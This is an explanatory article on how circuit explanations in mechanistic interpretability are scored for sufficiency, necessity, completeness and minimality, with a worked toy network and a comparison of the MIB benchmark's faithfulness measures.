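# Sufficiency, necessity and calibration as metrics for circuit explanations, and how to choose a random baseline for them

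## What a circuit claim says and what is measured

In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computation, a circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour. A typical circuit explanation names a few dozen components of a language model and says that they produce a behaviour such as picking the right name to end a sentence. To test sufficiency, researchers run the circuit with the rest of the network switched off. To test necessity, they switch off the circuit and leave the rest running. To test calibration, they compare the importance scores used to select the circuit with the measured effects of changing the components. The results mean little without knowing how a random part of the same network would score.

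### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a number, its logit; the higher the logit, the more probable the token. In between, each token position carries a long vector, the residual stream. Every layer contains a set of attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks all work the same way at their edges: they read the residual stream and add their output back to it. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

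$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the input text in vector form, and each later term is what one layer's heads and MLP block added.

Components add to the stream rather than replace it, so a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph in which each component has an edge to every later one, through which the later component reads the earlier one's output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. That makes 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, with far more edges between them.

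A circuit is a subset of this graph. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a subgraph that includes the input, the output and some of the edges connecting them. Its complement is everything outside it. Many papers make a coarser selection, choosing whole components instead of edges. Under the counting rules of one standard benchmark, including a component in the circuit also includes all its outgoing edges. Other papers build finer circuits from single neurons, or from features, which are patterns of activation that stand for a recognisable concept.

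*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads when tracing and testing the circuit, and left all MLP blocks running, so their claim is about heads. The circuit's share of the model depends on the unit counted. It contains 18% of the model's heads, but each head performs its function at particular token positions, and the circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. Anyone comparing it with a random subset of the same size has to decide which percentage to match.

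Researchers who propose a circuit for a task claim that a particular subset of the model's components performs it. They usually don't claim that this is the smallest such subset, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Other subsets may also perform the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models by running the same discovery method several times. The circuits differed in their edges, but the paper found no reliable evidence that they computed different things.

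### Clean and corrupted inputs

The 26 heads are the proposed circuit for a task that Wang and colleagues named indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. An input like this, which elicits the behaviour, is called the clean input.

To find out which parts of the network matter for the choice of name, we need a second prompt that differs only in which name is correct. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, create this corrupted input by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The corrupted input has the same length and grammar as the clean one, and a name should come next in both.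 Components that only handle English syntax, or only detect that a name should come next, therefore behave much the same on both prompts, so the comparison doesn't pick them out.

Other corruptions isolate other things. Heimersheim and Nanda list several for this task; carried over to the prompt above, they look like this.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from "Mary and John … John" | What the comparison can locate |
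|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | the answer is now the second name | the value and position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Mary | the answer changes but still stands first | its value, not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | new names in the same pattern | where the model represents the names |
| Mary and John … Alice | no name repeats | whatever depends on a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | new names, none repeated | all the components relevant to the task |

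So the corrupted input is part of the definition of the behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who built the *MIB* benchmark to compare circuit-finding methods, give IOI as an example. If the corrupted prompt swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which is not quite the same as producing the indirect object. Two teams that use different corrupted prompts may report different circuits even if neither has made a mistake.

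### Putting a number on the behaviour

Every score also needs a behaviour metric $M$, a single number that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. Circuit papers mostly use one of three metrics.

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, here the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI sentences. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$).

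Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer above the alternatives, so it depends on which alternatives are included. In Wang and colleagues' data, the right name ranked above the wrong name on 99.3% of prompts. Mueller and colleagues had the model generate its continuation freely, so the right name had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary, and GPT-2 small was correct on 92% of their own IOI prompts.

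The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole probability distribution over next tokens, $P$, with the distribution after an intervention, $Q$. It is the sum over all tokens of $P \log(P/Q)$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive when they differ, whether the intervention improves or worsens the model's predictions.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream, to which components add their outputs. A head that adds one unit in favour of Mary therefore moves the metric by about one unit, whatever the other heads do. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since a component can contribute a lot to the correct answer without changing the result on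 any prompt from wrong to right.

The logit difference can also make damage to the model look like an improvement. If the model starts out strongly favouring the wrong name, as it does on a corrupted prompt, an intervention that only damages the model will pull the two logits together and so raise the score. A score based on KL divergence is harder to improve by leaving out components that work against the answer, but it also reflects a good deal of variation unrelated to the task.

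### Measured effects and cheap estimates

Ablating a component means replacing its activation (the vector it outputs) with a reference value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a collection of prompts, which removes whatever varies between the prompts and keeps whatever they share. Resample ablation sets it to the value the component takes on a different input, most often the corrupted one. The choice of method affects every score computed using ablation.

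With a metric and a reference value in hand, the measured effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ is a subtraction:

$$s(S,x) = M(\text{model}) - M(\text{model with } S \text{ ablated})$$

$S$ can be one head, one edge or a whole circuit, and researchers usually average $s$ over many prompts. A positive value means that $S$ was helping, but $s$ can also be negative. Wang and colleagues replaced what individual heads sent directly to the output and found that three heads in the last few layers strongly supported the right name. Replacing the output of either of two other heads raised the logit difference, because those heads had been pushing against that name. Papers that report only the absolute value of $s$ lose this distinction.

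The usual way of obtaining $s$ with a resampled value is activation patching, which also goes by the names interchange intervention and causal tracing. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record $M$.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the activations of $S$.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the activations of $S$ with the saved ones, let all later components recompute, and record $M$ once more.

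The effect is the first $M$ minus the last. Later components recompute, so the effect includes their response to the change. To test a single edge, one makes the replacement only in the input to one later component. One can also patch in the other direction, pasting clean activations into a corrupted run to see which ones restore the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda work in this direction, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric and can pick out different components.

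Activation patching needs a separate run for every component or edge, which soon becomes expensive. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one estimate from calculus. Treat $M$ as a function of a component's activation $h$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

$$M(h_{\text{corr}}) \approx M(h_{\text{clean}}) + (h_{\text{corr}} - h_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}$$

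and moving terms around gives the attribution score, an estimate of $s$:

$$a = (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corr}})^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes with the activation, and the bracket is how far patching would move the activation. A single backward pass yields the gradients for the whole network, so *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) could score every edge of a model with two forward passes and one backward pass.

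The estimate is linear, so it can be inaccurate when the true metric is not. It fails completely when the metric is KL divergence from the clean output. This divergence reaches its minimum of zero on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every component gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task metrics such as the logit difference.

Most discovery methods score every component or edge, then select a subset, in the simplest case the $k$ with the highest scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe these two stages in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses an older procedure that starts at the output and works backwards, patching one edge at a time and discarding those whose measured effect falls below a threshold.

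### A toy network

Real circuits are too large to work through by hand, so it helps to have a network small enough to check every score on paper. This one has ten components. Eight are attention heads: A, B and six inert heads that have no influence on the output. Two are MLP blocks: C, which matters, and D, which is inert as well. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the state of A, B and C, with 1 for intact and 0 for ablated. The output, which one can read as a logit difference, is

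$$\text{output} = 4c\,(a + b - ab)$$

The bracket equals 1 if at least one of A and B is intact and 0 if both are gone, so either can fully replace the other. C multiplies the bracket, so the output is 0 without C. The behaviour therefore needs C AND (A OR B), in the logic-gate terms that Heimersheim and Nanda also use for a small example of this kind. The formula also accepts values between 0 and 1, so it has a gradient, and one can compute attribution scores for it as well as measured effects.

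Both features have counterparts in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that normally do little for the IOI task but start copying the right name to the output when the heads that usually do so are knocked out. The substitution tends to be partial in real models, whereas it is perfect in the toy network. As for C, the same team found in early tests that the model could lose any single MLP block except the first and still do the task well.

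We can ask three questions about a proposed circuit, such as A and C in the toy network or 26 heads in GPT-2 small. Does the behaviour survive when everything outside the circuit is ablated? Does it break down when the circuit is ablated and everything else is kept? Do the attribution scores used to select the components match the measured effects of ablating them, in size as well as in order?

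## Sufficiency: running the circuit alone

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit on IOI sentences by replacing the output of every other attention head in GPT-2 small with its average over prompts of the same form that contained three unrelated names. The intact model had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit alone reached 3.10, or 87% of that. Many later circuit papers report a similar number, but they compute it in different ways, and the same circuit can score well under one formula and badly under another.

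### The main formulas

Let $M_{\text{full}}$ be the behaviour metric's value for the intact model, $M_C$ its value when only the circuit runs, and $M_\varnothing$ its value with everything ablated, including the circuit. Many papers call this last case the empty circuit.

| Score | Formula | Perfect match | How to read other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio | $M_C / M_{\text{full}}$ | 1 | 0 means that the metric itself is 0, for example no preference between two names |
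| Normalised score | $(M_C - M_\varnothing)/(M_{\text{full}} - M_\varnothing)$ | 1 | 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model |
| Absolute difference | $\lvert M_{\text{full}} - M_C \rvert$ | 0 | the size of the miss, in the metric's own units |
| KL divergence | $\sum P \log (P/Q)$, with $P$ from the model and $Q$ from the circuit | 0 | grows without limit as the two distributions move apart |

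Wang and colleagues' 87% is a plain ratio, and Barez and colleagues use the same formula for their sufficiency score. The formula works well when the fully ablated model scores about zero. That should be true in the 2022 test, because with every head replaced by an average, nothing carries the names to the end of the sentence, and the model can't distinguish the right one.

Multiple-choice questions are different because a model can score well above zero even on a corrupted prompt. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits behind a model's answer to a single prompt, and tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on marketing questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Their metric was the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. On one question the model scored 0.96, and it still scored 0.53 on the corrupted version, which lacked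 the information needed to answer. Wu and Barez suggest position bias as a possible cause, where the model favours an option because of its place in the list.

Suppose that a circuit scores 0.60 on this question. Its plain ratio is 0.60/0.96, or 0.63, which looks like a respectable partial explanation. But an empty circuit would get 0.53/0.96, or 0.55, for doing nothing. The normalised score subtracts that head start:

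$$\frac{0.60 - 0.53}{0.96 - 0.53} = \frac{0.07}{0.43} \approx 0.16$$

So the circuit accounts for about a sixth of what the model gains from reading the real question.

The normalised score also depends on the ablation, which sets its zero point. If researchers patch everything with values from the corrupted IOI prompt that swaps which name is correct, the model prefers John as strongly as it used to prefer Mary, so $M_\varnothing$ is about −3.56 and the denominator is 7.12. A circuit with no preference between the names then scores 3.56/7.12, or 0.5, and a circuit that reached 3.10 would score 0.94 instead of 0.87. Studies also differ in which components they ablate to measure $M_\varnothing$. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits among attention heads only, so their fully ablated model still runs all its MLP blocks.

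The distance forms have no denominator, so they are more stable but harder to compare between tasks. An error of 0.46 is small relative to a logit difference of 3.56 but large relative to one of 0.5. The choice between distances may matter little in practice. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tracked KL divergence and a separate measure of circuit error, and found the two highly correlated in all its experiments.

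A circuit can also fail as an explanation by answering correctly where the full model answers wrongly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores a circuit by how often it agrees with the full model, whether or not the model's answer is correct. For each prompt, it fixes a set of candidate answers and counts the circuit as agreeing if it chooses the candidate that the full model ranks highest.

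### Why scores leave the range from 0 to 1

The normalised score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. According to Wu and Barez, it usually stays between 0 and 1 on purpose-built tasks such as IOI, but often fell outside that range on MMLU. They give the three questions below, with scores computed before rounding. The last column shows their bounded alternative.

| Question | Intact model | Corrupted input | Circuit alone | Normalised score | Bounded score |
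|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, the model does only slightly better with the real question than with the corrupted one. The denominator is therefore just 0.12, which turns a modest difference into a score above 2. On question 2, the model does better on the corrupted input, so the denominator is negative, and the circuit scores above 1 even though it performs worse than the full model (0.09 against 0.17). On question 3, the circuit, with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 edges, does worse than no circuit at all.

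A score can also exceed 1 when the denominator is not small, if the circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour. In the toy network, the circuit of A and C gives an output of 4, the same as the full network, so it scores 1. Replacing one inert head with one that always lowers the output by 1 reduces the full network's output to 3, while the output with everything ablated stays at 0. A and C alone still give 4, so their normalised score is now 4/3, or about 1.33. The score rises because the circuit now omits part of how the network arrives at its output.

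Wu and Barez's bounded score, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF), takes the distance between circuit and model, divides it by the gap between clean and corrupted input, and caps the result at 1 before subtracting it from 1:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{M_{\text{full}} - M_C}{M_{\text{full}} - M_\varnothing}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

The fraction equals 1 minus the normalised score, so on a single prompt one can convert the normalised score directly into the bounded score. The two scores are identical between 0 and 1. As the normalised score rises from 1 to 2, the bounded score falls from 1 to 0, so 1.32 on question 2 becomes 0.68. Normalised scores below 0 or above 2 become 0. Overshooting the model therefore lowers the bounded score as much as undershooting it by the same amount.

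The bound keeps a few extreme values from dominating an average, but the score still depends heavily on the denominator. The circuit for question 1 differed from the model by 0.14 and scored 0. The same difference would score 0.67 on question 3, where the gap between clean and corrupted input is 0.43. Using this score, Wu and Barez report that circuits containing 1.3% of the edges recover, on average, about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question. To reach that figure, they had to generate several candidate circuits for each question and keep the best.

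### Averaging first or dividing first

Circuit papers usually score a circuit on many prompts. One can average the metric over all prompts and then take a single ratio, or compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. A made-up example with two prompts is enough to show that the two methods can give different results.

| | Intact model | Fully ablated | Circuit alone | Normalised score |
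|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.00 |
| Average of the metric | 2.25 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.98 |

Averaging before dividing gives 0.98, the score of an almost perfect circuit, while averaging the two ratios gives 2.45. Prompt 2 barely involves the behaviour, since ablating the whole network reduces performance by only 0.1, but its small denominator makes it dominate the average of ratios.

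Averaging first also has a weakness, because opposite errors cancel. For example, if the circuit differs from the model by 0.4 on one prompt and by 0.3 in the other direction on the next, the mean absolute difference is 0.35, but the averages differ by only 0.05. Wang and colleagues averaged before comparing, so their shortfall of 0.46 doesn't rule out larger differences on individual sentences.

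Papers use both conventions, sometimes in the same work. Barez and colleagues divide one average by another in their sufficiency score, but average a ratio over pairs of prompts in a different score, counterfactual effect recovery. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also average before dividing. The choice may matter for a result that Wu and Barez report for IOI on GPT-2 small. With 1,000 of 32,491 edges, a single circuit for the whole task recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance, while circuits built for individual prompts recovered less than 50% on average. They attribute the gap to noisy gradients and interactions between edges. But the first figure describes the whole dataset and the second is a mean of per-prompt scores, so some of the gap could come from the averaging.

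On a single prompt, a circuit's score can also rise, fall and rise again as the circuit gains edges, instead of improving steadily. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains this by picturing the functions computed by the circuit and the model as two curves. A circuit of 10 edges may compute a function quite unlike the model's, yet the curves can cross at the prompt being tested. Adding edges can then bring the circuit closer to the model overall while moving it away at that prompt. The paper therefore prefers a pessimistic score for single prompts, under which a circuit's unfaithfulness cannot increase as it gains edges. Averaging over many prompts also helps, because two different functions are unlikely to coincide on all of them.

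### Isolation and restoration

All the scores so far come from a test we can call isolation. Researchers run the clean prompt, hold every component outside the circuit at a reference value, and let only the circuit compute. Other papers use "sufficiency" for a different test, restoration, in which researchers paste the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run and let everything else recompute.

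Vaidyanathan and colleagues use restoration as their measure of sufficiency when they search for circuits, and isolation under the name of faithfulness when they evaluate them. Barez and colleagues' counterfactual effect recovery is the normalised form of restoration:

$$\frac{M(\text{corrupted run with clean } C) - M(\text{corrupted run})}{M(\text{clean run}) - M(\text{corrupted run})}$$

The two tests can give opposite results when a component holds the information that decides the answer but can't produce the answer alone. Suppose X reads the prompt, Y transforms X's output, and Z turns Y's output into an answer, and the proposed circuit is Y. In the restoration test, Y's clean activation is patched into the corrupted run, Z recomputes from it and gives the right answer, and Y scores 1. In the isolation test, X and Z stay frozen at their corrupted values, so Y gets no useful input, Z's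 frozen output doesn't depend on Y, and Y scores 0.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, had to choose between these tests and say why they chose restoration. They studied how language models of the Pythia family make a verb agree with its subject, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" (which calls for "is") and "The keys to the cabinet" (which calls for "are"). Their metric is the agreement gap, $G$: the average log-probability of the first sentence's verb minus that of the second's. They run the first sentence with the circuit's activations taken from the second, and compute

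$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{first}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{first}} - G_{\text{second}}}$$

A score of 1 means that swapping the circuit's activations changes the verb as much as swapping the subject does. The sentences mirror each other, so the two gaps in the denominator should have similar sizes and opposite signs. For example, if the gaps are 3.5 and −3.5, a swap that makes "is" and "are" equally likely scores 0.5. To measure how many neurons the circuit needed, Yao and colleagues required at least 50% on both this score and a separate necessity score.

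They rejected isolation because it is hard to define the complement of a circuit, especially when the circuit is a single component. To isolate one attention head, they would have to freeze the rest of the model, including the components that feed into the head and those that use its output. Much of their work tests single heads to find which ones carry the subject's number to the verb, and restoration is a sensible test for that. They conclude that 18 neurons and one attention head capture the main channel for agreement in Pythia-1b. This is strong evidence about where the model keeps the subject's number and how it moves it, but it doesn't show that those 19 components could choose the verb with the rest of the model off, because the rest was running throughout the test.

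Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, argue that restoration can't establish sufficiency, because a circuit tested inside a working model may rely on features that other parts compute. They instead used a severe form of isolation, setting every parameter outside the circuit to zero except the embeddings and normalisation parameters. They looked for a subset of parameters that, run this way, predicts each next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, a subset containing 0.17% of the eligible parameters made predictions whose surprisals (negative log-probabilities) correlated at 0.959 with those of a simple table of word pairs, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

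This subnetwork does something simpler than the full model, so the full model would be the wrong standard to compare it with. Chang and Bergen also propose replacing the usual starting point, the empty circuit, with a small subnetwork whose behaviour researchers already understand. Researchers could then add circuits to it and see how the circuits build on one another.

Their objection is decisive against a claim that a circuit carries out a whole task, such as Wang and colleagues' claim about IOI. It has less force against a claim that a component transmits one piece of information. If a paper reports "sufficiency" without naming the test, readers can't tell which of these claims the number supports.

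### Scoring every size at once

A sufficiency score should also be reported with the circuit's size. In the original toy network, the circuit of A and C scores 1, but so do the full network of ten components and every circuit that adds inert components to A and C. Among circuits with equal scores, smaller ones are more informative, but a method that does well at one size may do badly at another.

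The MIB benchmark deals with this by testing a range of sizes. In the 2025 shared task built on it, Arad and colleagues asked for nine circuits from each method, containing at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the model. They isolated each circuit by patching its complement with activations from a corrupted prompt, and computed the normalised score $f$. Plotting $f$ against the proportion $k$ of the model in the circuit gives a curve, from which MIB derives two numbers:

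$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. The first version of the benchmark paper labelled them F+ and F=. Mueller and colleagues concede that the upper and lower limits of faithfulness are unclear, which is one reason the benchmark also includes a model with a known circuit.

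Two hypothetical methods show how far CPR and CMD can diverge. The first finds circuits that recover nothing at any of the nine sizes, so $f$ stays at 0 up to 50% and then rises in a straight line to 1 for the full model. The second finds circuits that leave out all the opposing components, so $f$ is 2 at each of the nine sizes and then falls to 1 for the full model. Both methods have a CMD of 0.75, but the second looks much better on CPR, with 1.75 against 0.25 for the first.

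CPR is suited to finding the components that make a model good at a task, and CMD to explaining what the model does, including what it does badly. Arad and colleagues recommend the two measures for roughly these purposes. Overshoot is common in the published results. For example, EAP-IG-inputs, a variant of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, has a CPR of 3.20 for IOI on Gemma-2. This means that, on average over all sizes, its circuits moved the metric more than three times as far from the fully ablated level as the whole model did.

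The same method has a CMD of 0.04 on the same task and model. The two figures can't describe the same circuits, because the area between a curve and 1 is never smaller than CPR minus 1, which is 2.20 here. The same edge scores probably yielded two families of circuits, depending on how the edges were ranked. Ranking by signed score puts the opposing edges last and produces overshoot, while ranking by absolute size adds the strong opposing edges early.

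*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* raises an objection to CMD at this point.

A method that correctly identifies strong opposing components will include them in its circuits, which lowers $f$ and so worsens its CMD. The 2025 paper criticizes this penalty and reports its CMD results only in an appendix. The criticism is fair for small circuits, where the method may add opposing edges before the supporting edges they offset. It is weaker for larger circuits, because the full model also contains the opposing components, and a circuit without them describes a different model.

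In November 2025, Arad and colleagues reported these scores on MIB's private test set, shown here for IOI on GPT-2 small and for simple multiple-choice questions on Llama-3.1 8B. A dash marks a missing entry.

| Method | IOI: CMD | IOI: CPR | Multiple choice: CMD | Multiple choice: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | – | 0.74 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
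| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Stable-sign edge selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | – | – |

Stable-sign selection rescores the edges on resampled data, drops those whose sign keeps changing, and controls the share of positive edges in the circuit. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of four methods. Arad and colleagues single out stable-sign selection for its CMD and the hybrid ensemble for its CPR. On IOI, the leading methods all have a CMD between 0.02 and 0.03, so CMD no longer separates them. On the multiple-choice task, the ranking depends on the measure. Stable-sign selection has the highest CPR among the methods in the table, but by far the worst CMD apart from random selection. On the hardest task, the challenge set of the ARC science exam, plain edge attribution patching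 has the best CMD of any method with an entry (0.18), ahead of both its refinements.

Newer methods are difficult to rank against these because papers choose different measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for a modified gradient method on Llama 3.1. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its importance scores by training, leads its MIB results with average CPR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this method's circuits for IOI on GPT-2 overshoot the full model considerably, and that their own method, JuntaLearner, beats its released circuits on CMD in a single untuned run on MIB's public test set. They are comparing a rival's method with their own, but the two measures should disagree in this way when circuits overshoot, because overshooting improves CPR and worsens CMD.

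Vaidyanathan and colleagues also criticise CPR and CMD for measuring circuit size on a linear scale. Going from 1 to 2% of the model counts as much as going from 50 to 51%, where nearly every method has already recovered the behaviour. Half of the total area belongs to circuits larger than half the model, which nobody would offer as an explanation. For subject-verb agreement on Qwen3-1.7B, they show one curve that recovers the behaviour early and another that recovers it late and then overshoots. CPR and CMD both rank the late curve above the early one. Their alternative, the circuit recognition score, uses a logarithmic size axis, on which going from 1 to 2% counts as much as going from 25 to 50%, and it ranks the early curve first.

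## Necessity: removing the circuit, and why the two tests can disagree

The necessity test checks whether the model depends on the circuit. It may not, even if the circuit can produce the behaviour on its own. Wang and colleagues give the example of an imaginary model with two identical, separate chains of components, which needs only one of them to give the right answer. Either chain gets a perfect sufficiency score, but removing it doesn't change the model's answer, because the other chain still works.

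### The necessity score

Let $M_{\setminus C}$ be the metric's value when the circuit is ablated and its complement runs. The necessity score is the fraction of performance lost:

$$\text{necessity}(C) = \frac{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\setminus C}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_\varnothing}$$

If ablating a circuit lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.89, and ablating the whole model lowers it to 0, the necessity score is 2.67/3.56, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the model without the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model.

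Ablating the circuit is the same operation as running the complement alone, so necessity also equals 1 minus the complement's normalised sufficiency score, which is 0.25 in this example. A circuit is highly necessary when its complement is unfaithful.

Like the sufficiency score, the necessity score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP block in GPT-2 small except the first, the logit difference on IOI fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so the wrong name had the higher logit. With a floor of 0, that is a loss of 131% of the original logit difference.

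Papers differ on how much performance must drop for a circuit to count as necessary. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, call a circuit necessary if ablating it lowers performance at all. Chang and Bergen require the target behaviour to disappear and ideally want the model's other behaviour to stay intact. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, measure the KL divergence and accuracy after removal, and call the result completeness. Wang and colleagues had already used that word for a stricter test, which removes the same components from the circuit and the model and compares what is left.

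"Necessary" can also mean three different things. It can mean that the behaviour breaks down when the entire circuit is ablated. It can mean that every component in the circuit is needed, a property that Wang and colleagues call minimality. The weakest claim, partial necessity, is only that removing the circuit hurts performance more than removing something else, such as a random subset of the same size. A circuit whose removal lowers performance by 10% can be partially necessary if removing the alternative lowers it by 2%.

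A circuit can be necessary as a whole even if some of its components are not. Chang and Bergen point out that a full model is trivially both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, although many of its parts play no role in any given task.

### Both scores on the toy network

The toy network outputs $4c(a + b - ab)$, which is 4 with everything intact and 0 with everything ablated, so both scores are easy to calculate.

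| Subset | Output of the subset alone | Sufficiency | Output of the rest alone | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {C} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| {D} | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

C is necessary because nothing reaches the output without it, but it can't produce anything unless A or B is intact.

A scores 0 on both tests, just like the inert block D. A has no effect on its own because C is off, and when A is removed, B replaces it. The two scores therefore can't distinguish a replaceable component from an irrelevant one. If we ablate B first, we can tell them apart, because removing A then lowers the output from 4 to 0, while removing D still changes nothing.

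The circuit of A and C gets a perfect score on both tests, but it is an incomplete account of the network. Someone who knew only this circuit would expect the network to fail without A, but the network would still output 4 because B can replace A. The necessity score doesn't reveal this, because any set that contains C has a necessity of 1.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test to catch this kind of omission. Let $F(S)$ be the average of the metric when only the set $S$ runs, and let $M$ now stand for the whole model. For every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$, they require the incompleteness score to be small:

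$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

The circuit should behave like the model both when they are intact and when the same components are removed from both. The circuit of A and C has four possible subsets $K$.

| Removed from both | Circuit's output | Network's output | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

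The sufficiency test removes nothing from the circuit, and the necessity test removes all of it, leaving the model with only the complement. A complete circuit therefore passes both tests, as Chang and Bergen also note. We can detect that B is missing only by removing A. If we add B to the circuit, the incompleteness score is 0 for every choice of $K$.

The number of subsets doubles with each added component, so 26 heads have about 67 million. Wang and colleagues could test only a few, which they chose in three ways:

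- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed whole classes of heads with the same function, such as all the heads that copy the right name to the output.
- They built subsets one head at a time, with a greedy search for large incompleteness scores.

The random subsets and the classes gave small scores, but the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets mixed different kinds of heads. One contained two heads that copy names to the output, two induction heads (which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word) and one head that attends to the previous word. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell from such mixtures what their circuit was missing.

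The greedy search looks for the worst case, so its score for one circuit should be compared with its score for another. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with 13 heads, which left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right name. Run alone, it matched the model about as well as the 26-head circuit did. But when they removed the same random subsets or whole classes of heads from the model and the smaller circuit, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. The greedy search found similarly large gaps between model and circuit for both circuits, so neither passes the hardest version of the test, but the random and class tests support the larger one.

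A complete circuit may still contain useless components, since the full network is complete too. For minimality, Wang and colleagues require that every component $v$ in the circuit matters after the removal of some set $K$ of other components:

$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right| \text{ is large for some } K$$

In the circuit of A, B and C, removing A alone has no effect, but removing A after B has been removed lowers the output from 4 to 0, so A passes. D would fail because removing it never changes the output.

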